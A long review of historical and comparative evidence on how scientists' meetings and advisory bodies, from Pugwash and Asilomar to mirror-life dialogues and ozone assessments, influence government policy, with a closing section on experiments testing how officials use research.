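In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than expected. Fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of them died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. All but one of the eleven were Nobel laureates.

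*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the conferences from their start in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met on the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. They came as individuals and talked in private, a format that organizers of AI dialogues have since borrowed. A small committee chose the participants for later conferences and sent the proceedings to heads of state. By 1962 a conference drew 175 people.

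The organizers had trouble finding money that did not damage their reputation. Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences, but many Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet, and the committee cut its ties with him to protect its neutrality. An Austrian foundation largely funded the other two. Although private, its support suited the Austrian government, which wanted the country to become a centre of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s, each host country's national academy paid for the conference. In China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany, scientific institutions like these also acted as go-betweens with the government.

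Officials were suspicious of Pugwash at first, but over the 1960s and 1970s they gradually accepted it as a useful unofficial channel between East and West, and heads of state began sending messages of support. Many participants also advised their governments, so they could relay arguments from the meetings. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives to find out whether this changed policy.

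A Pugwash proposal on nuclear testing reached both the Soviet and American leaders. At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground tests with fewer foreign inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed the underground tests that the black boxes were meant to detect.

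The test ban had other causes. Fallout had alarmed the public for years, and Khrushchev had halted Soviet tests in 1958. Eisenhower joined the pause later that year, and Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* counts the pause among the steps that led to the treaty.

Pugwash probably contributed more to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders initially saw nothing wrong with such defences. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past them. Soviet scientists resisted the argument but gradually accepted it. Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending missile defence when he met President Johnson in June 1967. A year later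 the Soviet Union agreed to talks, and it signed the treaty eight years after the Udaipur conference.

Historians have good evidence that Americans made the argument at Pugwash and that Soviet policy later changed. The evidence is weaker for the step between, in which Soviet scientists would have had to persuade their leaders. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a memorandum for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including both treaties. He wrote it only months after the missile treaty, but he had an interest in making the conferences look useful. While working on his book, Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Moscow had another reason to want limits, since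 Washington had announced a missile defence of its own in September 1967.

Later assessments of the scientists' influence differ. A reviewer in Physics Today found Evangelista's argument in *Unarmed Forces* powerful, partly because officials in both countries had tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The book's publisher acknowledges in its summary that many observers think the peace movements had negligible influence. Some critics have gone further and described Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues take a middle position, that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have influenced policy directly. They add that many of the documents that could settle the matter are still classified.

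Pugwash's ties to governments gave it influence but also made it less independent. In 1971 one scholar doubted that it was consistently non-governmental, because Communist countries sent official delegations. A Soviet scientist who could speak freely would have been a better partner in discussion but might have had nobody in Moscow to report to.

### Asilomar and the research guidelines

By 1973 molecular biologists could join DNA from different species, and some worried about what would happen if an altered bacterium escaped from a laboratory. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In it, the committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for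 an international meeting.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The academy convened it without a government order, though two government agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation, paid for it. About 140 people attended. They agreed that most of the postponed work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, this meant using more secure laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside the lab. They wanted researchers to keep postponing a few experiments.

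NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. The agency issued its guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. They followed the conference's basic approach and applied to anyone with an NIH grant, but private companies did not have to obey them.

The timing and content of the guidelines strongly suggest that the scientists shaped them. However, NIH created its committee in response to the 1974 letter, so some guidelines would probably have followed even without the conference. The biologists also had an unusual advantage. They had already stopped work and wanted rules so that they could start again, and the agency that could write those rules paid for much of the research.

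Critics objected to both the agenda and the guest list. The organizers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, leaving laboratory safety, a subject on which molecular biologists could claim to be the experts. Most participants were scientists, with a handful of lawyers and some journalists. Nobody represented laboratory workers or the towns around the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it.

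The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within four days, but it left other people's concerns unresolved. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and imposed its own temporary halt on some of the research. In Cash and colleagues' terms, Asilomar was credible and salient to NIH but lacked legitimacy with people who had not been there. It still led to national guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with their idea of thresholds unless the city's residents did not count as an important audience in 1975. Later organizers have tried to include a somewhat wider group. Open Philanthropy's *Science History Institute Conference Fellowships* describes a $250,000 grant that helped early- and mid-career people attend a conference on the "spirit of Asilomar".

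### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life almost always uses just one of them. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. A whole bacterium made of mirror molecules would be far more dangerous, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that scientists are at least a decade away from being able to make one.

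In opening remarks at a workshop, Smith (2025) pointed to a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *WIRED* that had already raised similar concerns about mirror organisms. But nobody had assessed the risk thoroughly until 2024, when a working group of 38 scientists did so after small private meetings, which Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes. The group included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates. It concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

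A new non-profit organization, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has helped to keep the discussion going, and eleven of the scientists advise it. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* page records a 2024 grant for "scientist-led dialogues", and the fund also receives money through the charity Founders Pledge. Official bodies took up the subject quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
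| 12 December 2024 | The working group publishes its warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report |
| 27 January 2025 | The Congressional Research Service briefs the US Congress |
| June 2025 | Conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris |
| September 2025 | Workshops in Manchester and at the US National Academies in Washington |
| 5 February 2026 | The World Health Organization publishes its questions and answers |
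| By July 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board publishes a brief, and the UK government commits to work on the risk |
| September 2026 | Date set for a summit in Singapore |
| 17 November 2026 | The research organization RAND publishes a guide for policymakers |

The warning clearly caused much of this attention. Both the WHO document and the briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2025) cite the *Science* article, and the briefing appeared less than seven weeks after it. But the scientists also sought a response from officials. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the Washington workshop, records that the fund asked for the event. The academies' principles rule out sponsors that people may see as advocates, and a fund whose advisers had already called for a halt comes close to fitting that description.

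Some of the later attention also came from people who had given the original warning. RAND paid for *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) with its own money, but one co-author, Matthew Nicotra, had belonged to the 2024 working group. A count of official and expert documents on mirror life would therefore overstate how many people reached the same conclusion independently.

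Experts agree more about the goal than about how to reach it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, a co-chair of the working group, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. A poll in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) suggests less certainty. The organizers of a meeting asked 125 participants, including biosafety officers, life scientists and congressional staff, how risky it would be to create mirror life. The largest group (36%) did not know, while 34% considered it very or extremely risky. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering how to govern it.

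The Washington workshop was also divided. Some participants thought it was too early to choose safety measures, and one pointed to a lack of evidence for assessing the threat. Others looked for a point at which research should stop. A popular candidate is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because it might lead to a self-replicating organism. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* described the planned Singapore summit as a chance to build a consensus for prohibiting the mirror ribosome. This ban would be easier to state than one on "mirror life", but it would also stop chemists who want to use the ribosome to make drugs.

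Official bodies have mostly given advice or promised further work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for red lines and suggests a global forum to define them. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the UK has committed to working towards identifying and reducing the risks, and that an American and a Chinese non-governmental group have jointly called for national and international frameworks. Two funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have gone further and said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.

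The group gained attention within weeks and access within about a year, but governments have yet to adopt binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States begin work on laws and treaties at the same time, because they take so long.

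### What the successful meetings share

Well-known scientists gave each group a reputation before it had earned one of its own. Most of the groups also had members or allies with a second role closer to government. Taylor worked for a federal laboratory, Millionshchikov was a senior figure in the Soviet Academy, and Gordon Goodman brought Villach's conclusions to the Brundtland commission. This fits Rietig's finding that personal networks and direct approaches to officials matter, and it counts against the idea that influence requires distance from politics.

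Looking neutral seems to help too. Several founders of Pugwash were also senior figures in the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a Communist-led body that opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. Russell insisted on keeping the conferences separate from the federation. Although the two organizations shared a cause, only Pugwash became an accepted channel between East and West.

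Officials could also do something definite with the most successful proposals. They could put a dose limit in a regulation or require a certain type of laboratory for a certain type of experiment. How soon they acted varied greatly:

| Proposal | Official action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 16 months |
| ICRP's lower limit for workers, 1990 | EU directive, 1996 | 6 years |
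| Pugwash paper on missile defence, 1964 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 8 years |
| ICRP recommendations, 1977 | US radiation rules, 1991 | 14 years |

Asilomar led to rules quickly because both the scientists and NIH wanted them soon. The number of governments involved does not explain the differences in speed, since one American regulator took longer than the whole European Union. Mirror life resembles the Asilomar case in that researchers can hold back before anyone forces them to. But NIH could control much of the relevant American research through its grants, and no single funder has that power over mirror biology worldwide.

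### The meetings that failed

These common features may be misleading, because people rarely write the history of a meeting that achieved nothing. In an invented example, scientists hold 100 meetings and ten influence policy. Eight of those ten had members who advised governments, but so did 72 of the 90 that failed. The share is 80% in both groups, so meetings with such members were no more likely to influence policy. A historian who studied only the ten successes could not discover this and might credit the advisers.

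A commenter on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem that political scientists call "selecting on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by their outcomes. If the author had picked Pugwash because it was among the most successful unofficial dialogues, the case could not show how well such dialogues usually work. The commenter suggested that a better reason for choosing it was that it was one of the largest and longest-lasting. A researcher can judge size and duration without knowing what a dialogue achieved, although duration may still depend partly on success, since dialogues that fail may lose their funding.

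Successful meetings also leave more records, and their members often write the first accounts. Joseph Rotblat published two histories of Pugwash while he was its secretary general, a post he held until 1973. The small advisory group on greenhouse gases failed, but a historian still wrote about it, probably because the IPCC replaced it.

Some efforts related to the four cases were less successful. After 1945, associations of atomic scientists in the United States and Britain asked politicians for international control of nuclear weapons to prevent an arms race. They had eminent members, relevant expertise and a definite proposal, but the arms race still happened. The 1992 letter about mirror life appeared in the same journal as the 2024 warning, but more than thirty years passed before anyone made a full assessment. In 1992 the technology was further away and no organization existed to follow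 up the letter, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to the delay.

Mirror life is the only one of the four cases still unresolved, so researchers can record what officials think before the outcome is known. The poll of 125 participants is a start. Polling the same people again in a few years would show whether the meetings changed their minds, particularly if researchers also followed, for comparison, a few scientific warnings that have not led to a fund, a summit or a briefing for Congress.

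## Comparative studies of many advisory bodies

The history of one organization shows the order of events, but not whether the same features would lead to the same result elsewhere. Comparing several bodies can help, especially if some succeeded and others failed. Ideally, a researcher finds two places that are alike except in how scientists and officials work together. If officials use the science in only one of them, that difference is a plausible reason.

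Most of these comparisons cover fewer than a dozen cases, which makes coincidences likely. Suppose a researcher compares two successful and two unsuccessful bodies on twenty features, such as a large budget or a famous chairman. Suppose also that none of them matters and that each body has a 50% chance of having each one. A particular feature then has only a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both successes and neither failure, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 72%.

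Researchers also tend to judge for themselves which bodies succeeded, and they do so when they already know how officials reacted.

### Water, El Niño, crops and fish

Cash and colleagues based their theory partly on original case research in four fields. The water and El Niño research is the most informative because it compares places that used the science with places that did not. Most of the cases are working partnerships rather than panels that publish a collective view, so the lessons apply to scientific convenings only by analogy.

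Farmers in southwest Nebraska depend on the High Plains Aquifer, which people across the region have been overpumping. The manager of the local water district and the county extension agent, who advises farmers as part of a state university department, acted as brokers. Farmers and state officials chose questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. The US Geological Survey supplied modelling skill and peer review, university researchers added economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measured water levels in local wells. The collaboration, which began in the 1970s, produced models that all the parties could use.

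Several water districts in Texas had no such brokers. By the late 1990s their managers realized they needed to limit pumping, but they had few links with university researchers, federal scientists or state officials. As a result, they had no models to help them persuade local people or work out which limits would be effective.

The contrast fits the theory, but the causation could also be reversed. The Texas managers began building links with scientists once they wanted to regulate, so an early wish to regulate might explain why Nebraska had both brokers and models. Texas law also gives landowners stronger rights to groundwater than Nebraska law does, which may have delayed the Texas managers' wish to regulate.

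The El Niño comparison covers forecasts of the droughts and floods that this periodic warming of the Pacific brings. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, founded in 1994, serves Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States. Its staff meet regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry to learn what information they need. Local agencies supply rainfall and streamflow data, which allows the centre to forecast conditions in a particular river or on one side of an island.

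Southern Africa had no equivalent. A research institute at Columbia University in New York tried to fill part of the gap but struggled as a foreign organization. Farmers received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, funded both the Pacific centre and the New York institute, so the source of the money does not explain the difference. But Cash and colleagues cite research suggesting that some African farmers may have been unable to act on a forecast even if they understood it, a problem a local broker could not have solved.

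The other two fields provide weaker evidence. At an international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, plant breeders had kept farmers out of their trials to protect scientific standards, and produced crops that did not taste or store the way farmers wanted. The centre had begun to involve farmers, but too recently for anyone to know the results.

In the fisheries case, Canadian scientists estimated cod stocks using catches reported by offshore boats. The scientists had no way to include the shrinking catches of inshore fishermen, who disputed that the stock was healthy. The stock then collapsed, so the inshore fishermen's complaint about fairness was also a warning that the estimates might be wrong. Canada later opened the process to more people, and preliminary interviews suggested that this made the assessments more credible and legitimate.

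Cash and colleagues used these cases to propose a list of features of effective organizations, which closely follows Guston's criteria for boundary organizations and adds coordination among the groups involved. Nebraska and the Pacific centre had all or nearly all of these features, while Texas and southern Africa had few, so comparing the cases cannot show which features matter. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal version of the study, acknowledges that there was little systematic scholarship on how to design such institutions.

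### The Global Environmental Assessment project

The Harvard-based Global Environmental Assessment project, to which Agrawala and Franz belonged, examined scientific assessments of climate change, biodiversity, acid rain and other problems. Ronald Mitchell and others edited a book of its case studies, which opens with the chapter *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006).

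A report's influence seemed to depend on the long process around it, in which scientists, officials and others argue and learn from each other. The researchers had first expected the content of reports, and the links between their writers and readers, to explain most of the differences in influence. Halfway through, they decided that this was the wrong focus in almost every case.

Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, also emphasize process. They studied a UN environment report and an IPCC report on limiting climate change, and described how assessments spread ideas by changing who talks to whom. Their evidence comes from the perceptions of participants, who may overrate the value of meetings they gave their time to.

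The Harvard researchers settled on credibility, salience and legitimacy after their first round of cases, then re-examined those cases more systematically for the three attributes. They also added new cases, but the original ones were likely to fit a theory derived from them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they meant to explore propositions "rather than test hypotheses".

Some of the case studies support the theory better than others. Liliana Andonova attributed the different responses of Polish and Bulgarian officials to the way the European Union and the World Bank conducted their assessments, from data collection to the final report. But Stacy VanDeveer explained the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely by political change, and Wendy Torrance gave a similar explanation for the success of the 1985 Villach conference. In these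 two cases the design of the assessment apparently mattered less than the timing.

Noelle Eckley Selin's case also fits the theory poorly, but for a different reason. She studied assessments of long-lasting toxic chemicals that significantly influenced global negotiations even though they focused on Europe and North America. Governments elsewhere had reason to consider the assessments irrelevant or unfair. Either this concerned them less than the theory implies, or something else made up for it.

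### Why the ozone assessments succeeded and the biodiversity assessment did not

The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) compared eight assessments in order to advise the US government's climate research programme. The committee chose several for being the largest and best known, and two because the agencies funding the review had run them. It therefore left out obscure assessments, and it considered none of the eight a failure. But two of the eight had very different effects on policy.

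In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Over the next decade, small American, British and international panels each assessed the evidence, but none had enough standing across countries to support a treaty. The international assessment of 1985 was much broader. According to the National Research Council, it was essential to ending a ten-year deadlock and provided the scientific basis for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to halve CFC production and use.

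The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was meant to do something similar for the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the treaty's members never formally accepted it or used it in their work.

| | Ozone assessment, 1985 | Global Biodiversity Assessment, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Hundreds, from many countries | 1,100, including reviewers |
| Backing | WMO, UNEP and British, German and US agencies | UNEP, with a small budget |
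| Timing | Before the protocol | After the convention |
| Main question | How serious is the threat from CFCs? | What do scientists know about biodiversity? |
| Summary | None | 56 pages |

The National Research Council attributes the biodiversity assessment's weakness partly to the lack of a clear mandate from its intended audience. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1985 ozone assessment had no mandate from a treaty body either, although its seven official sponsors included agencies of governments that would negotiate the protocol. The ozone assessment also had no readable summary, so a summary was not essential.

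A better explanation is that the ozone scientists addressed a question that was holding up negotiations. The biodiversity assessors surveyed a whole field without analysing policies, and they worked at a global scale although most of the necessary action was national or regional. They sent the finished report to the treaty's members without having involved them in the assessment.

Besides its low salience, the assessment lacked legitimacy. Experts in developing countries complained that it neglected their concerns, such as foreign patents on products from basmati rice and the neem tree. Some governments were also uneasy about taking advice from an independent international group on a subject that affected property rights. Nobody can tell whether the lack of salience or of legitimacy did more damage.

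Circumstances also favoured the ozone assessment. It had fewer stakeholders to satisfy, and American industry came to support international controls before the protocol was signed. Even a perfectly designed biodiversity assessment might have had less influence.

The panels that governments set up under the Montreal Protocol allow a closer comparison, because they served the same treaty and reported on the same schedule. The panels on atmospheric science and on technology both strongly influenced decisions. The third panel covered the effects of ozone loss, and the National Research Council found no evidence that the substance of its reports ever mattered in policy debates. A formal mandate and a well-placed audience were evidently not enough to make a panel's findings influential.

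The technology panel also shows that an advisory body can gain credibility without peer review. Its organizers set up confidential working groups of experts from firms facing the same problem, such as how to make insulating foam with less CFC. Instead of sending the groups' reports out for peer review, the organizers relied on participants with overlapping expertise and competing interests to challenge one another's self-serving claims. This worked while companies and governments wanted answers to the same questions. As their interests diverged, recruiting experts became harder, and the panel's long success provoked a backlash from people who wanted to bring it back under political control.

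### Crop research in the tropics

By 2010 most of the evidence on linking research to decisions came from single projects in a few European and North American countries. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, tried to correct this by studying a research programme on how to raise rural incomes in the tropics without more deforestation. The programme, part of a worldwide group of crop-research centres, has worked at ten sites since 1994, including in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Sumatra.

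They found six kinds of boundary work, which they sorted by how people use the knowledge and whether users see it as coming from one source or several:

| Use of the knowledge | One authoritative source | Several, possibly conflicting, sources |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Deciding what counts as sound science | Combining disciplines |
| A decision by one user | Expert advice | Research done together with farmers |
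| Negotiation among several users | Scientific assessment | Political bargaining |

The table helps explain why advice on designing a convening often conflicts. A scientist who advises one minister needs to satisfy only that minister, while an assessment for negotiators must seem fair to governments that disagree. Clark and colleagues therefore argue that each kind of boundary work needs its own arrangements for participation, oversight and shared products.

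However, they chose a programme that had won an award for its science and looked for the kinds of work that contributed to its successes. They did not compare it with unsuccessful programmes that might have used the same methods. Guston was a co-author, and Clark and Nancy Dickson had worked on the earlier four-field study, so this is not an independent test of the theory.

### When the donor leaves

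None of these studies had data on what happens when a body suddenly loses its main funder. SERVIR, which NASA and the US aid agency USAID started in 2005, provides some early evidence. It worked through regional centres in Africa, Asia and Latin America to turn satellite data into services such as flood forecasts and drought maps. US government support ended in 2025.

*Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* (Deval, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examined why some services remained in use. The most durable ones had become part of an existing organization's routine. Kenya's drought agency, for example, put SERVIR's maps of seasonal water supplies into its monthly bulletins. Local institutions with a government mandate ran the services, and some obtained national or regional funding to continue them. Former trainees also took their skills to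 jobs in ministries.

Other services never got past the pilot stage because no local institution could commit the money, staff or technical skill. Use also fell when trained staff changed jobs or a supportive official was replaced. In East Africa, vandalism and broken equipment disrupted groundwater monitoring. At Lake Atitlán in Guatemala, an early model for forecasting harmful algae could not give timely daily warnings because the satellite data arrived late.

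These findings suggest that a donor should arrange local ownership and maintenance at the start, not when funding is about to run out. But Deval and colleagues' claim that the network "proved resilient to political change and funding cycles" is premature. They caution that little time has passed since the closure, and they describe selected examples without reporting what share of more than 50 services survived. Some of the co-authors also work for NASA. A flood forecast is also easier to build into an official's daily work than a panel's report on a distant risk.

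### Which predictions hold across cases

The best-supported prediction is that officials use advice more when they help choose the questions. Nebraska, the Pacific centre, the ozone technology panel and SERVIR's longer-lasting services all fit this prediction. The biodiversity assessment shows that officials can use advice less when they don't help choose the questions.

Guston's idea that a body should answer to both sides also fits these cases, though less conclusively. In Nebraska, a locally elected board could fire the water manager, who also had to follow state regulations. The Pacific centre depended on NOAA for contracts and on local agencies that could stop cooperating. But no study compared these brokers with similar ones who answered to only one side.

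The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Leaders of the ozone panels had unusual freedom to choose participants and run the process, which supports Haas and Stevens. But the biodiversity assessors were also independent and had little influence. The ozone panels also kept in close contact with governments about which questions to answer, so they come close to the arrangement in which officials influence the questions and experts control the text.

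Nobody has properly tested whether an assessment must reach a minimum on all three attributes.

It is also unknown whether time itself builds trust. The Harvard project advised practitioners to develop influence over time, but it classed the idea that assessors learn to do better as speculative, based on only one or two cases. The ozone panels had stable leaders who became more efficient, yet each new scientific assessment contributed less to decisions than the one before. Nebraska's partnership developed over decades, while the Pacific centre was producing useful forecasts within eight years of its founding.

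Older advisory bodies may also seem more trusted because the distrusted ones have closed. Studying SERVIR could help reduce this problem because its services had been running for different lengths of time when they all lost US support in 2025. If time builds trust, the older services should survive more often than newer ones with similar costs and local funding.

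## Experiments, surveys and citation counts on officials' use of research

Experiments can avoid the two main weaknesses of comparative studies, small numbers and hindsight. Researchers randomly choose which of several hundred officials receive some research, then compare those who received it with those who didn't. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from what the officials received. Citation counts can't isolate an effect this way, but they cover hundreds of thousands of documents.

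### A session for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides the best experimental evidence that research can change policy. It reports two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The larger one took place in late 2016 at a convention in Brasília for newly elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented studies showing that such letters work and handed out a short brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

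Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

Mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than the rest, and might have adopted the letters anyway. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invitees who did not attend. Their estimate implies that an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 21 points.

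The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor could simply order them. Weiss expected research to directly influence small decisions like this one. A panel that asks several ministries to accept a costly policy has a much harder task.

Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that some mayors had never heard of reminder letters, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. The mayors also had reason to trust the source, because their own national confederation organized the session with researchers from Columbia and Harvard. The experiment did not include the same session under a less familiar name, and Hjort and colleagues leave the credibility of different sources to later research.

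### Matching researchers with Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a longer form of contact, closer to what a convening's secretariat might do. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to two groups. In one, programme staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with a team of suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research material.

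In the first six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. The share of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23% higher in the matched group. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and the programme did not lead offices to introduce more child and family bills overall.

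This is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem. A bill could count because it called for a new study, and most bills in Congress never become law. Crowley and colleagues also helped run the programme they evaluated.

They also surveyed congressional staff. Matched offices placed 7% more value on research as a way to understand issues, but no more value on using it to design policy or defend a position. That pattern fits Weiss's view that research mostly changes how officials think. However, only one of the three measures changed, with a p-value of 0.04. If the programme had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would still have a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05 about 14% of the time.

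The trial also randomized 226 researchers. Those in the programme kept up their contact with policymakers, while contact fell among those who received only standard training. A convening that depends on volunteers might benefit from similar support, whatever its effect on officials.

### Training politicians to use evidence

In a newer trial, reported in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) tried to make politicians better at using research. They recruited 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, who all signed up for a two-hour online course without knowing which of two subjects it would cover. Half of the available sessions taught the use of evidence, with material from the European Commission's research centre, and the others taught how to organize citizens' assemblies. Both groups therefore spent the same amount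 of time and had shown the same interest in training.

The evidence course improved politicians' grasp of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it. In a related survey of 3,521 local politicians, Pereira and Zelizer found that both limited knowledge and political incentives reduced demand for evidence. A clearer report can help politicians with limited knowledge but does little to change their political incentives.

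Pereira and Zelizer registered the trial in July 2026, about a year and a half after it ended. The registration therefore did not commit them to particular outcomes in advance, which would have prevented them from reporting only the favourable ones.

### How officials update their beliefs

Research usually has to change what someone believes before it can change a decision on its merits. In their smaller experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their estimate about a third of the way towards that result, although roughly a quarter did not change theirs at all.

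Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not much more. A study in Colombia had almost 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under the standard statistical model, officials should have weighted the Colombian study, relative to their earlier beliefs, almost 11 times as heavily as the Jamaican one, but they weighted it only 1.8 times as heavily.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied the same problem more closely, with 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented study results, then assigned probabilities again.

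The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which can be written for this case as:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds an increase of 6. If the study's variance is also 4, then *k* is 0.5 and she should expect 4 points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 16, then *k* is 0.2 and she should expect 2.8 points.

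Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies. They also changed their beliefs more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and to hold that belief with too much confidence. The tendency to favour good news is less certain, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it among Brazilian officials and did not find it.

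Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, so a panel of researchers may not weigh uncertain findings correctly either. Discussion may help, since Vivalt and Coville cite earlier work in which structured deliberation improved how policy staff interpreted evidence. They also found that people responded better to precision when they saw a sample size instead of a confidence interval, which is useful to anyone who writes summaries for officials.

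Unwelcome findings can also make officials less interested in further experiments. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that when policymakers learned that a widely used programme did not work, they lowered their opinion of it, as the evidence warranted, but afterwards they also wanted fewer experiments. A panel that persuades officials with an unwelcome finding may therefore also make them less eager to consult it again.

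### What officials look for in evidence

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, studied which features of a piece of research make officials act on it. In November 2025, 1,713 employees of American cities and counties compared pairs of invented programmes, such as two ways to reduce evictions. A table described each programme on 15 points, including the size of its effect, how researchers had tested it and whether the council supported it. The descriptions varied at random, so Spohn and colleagues could estimate how much each one mattered:

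| Comparison | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (could be zero) |

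Officials cared a great deal about a study's findings and whether they could act on them, but very little about its methods. They even judged an otherwise identical study to be more rigorous when it reported a large effect.

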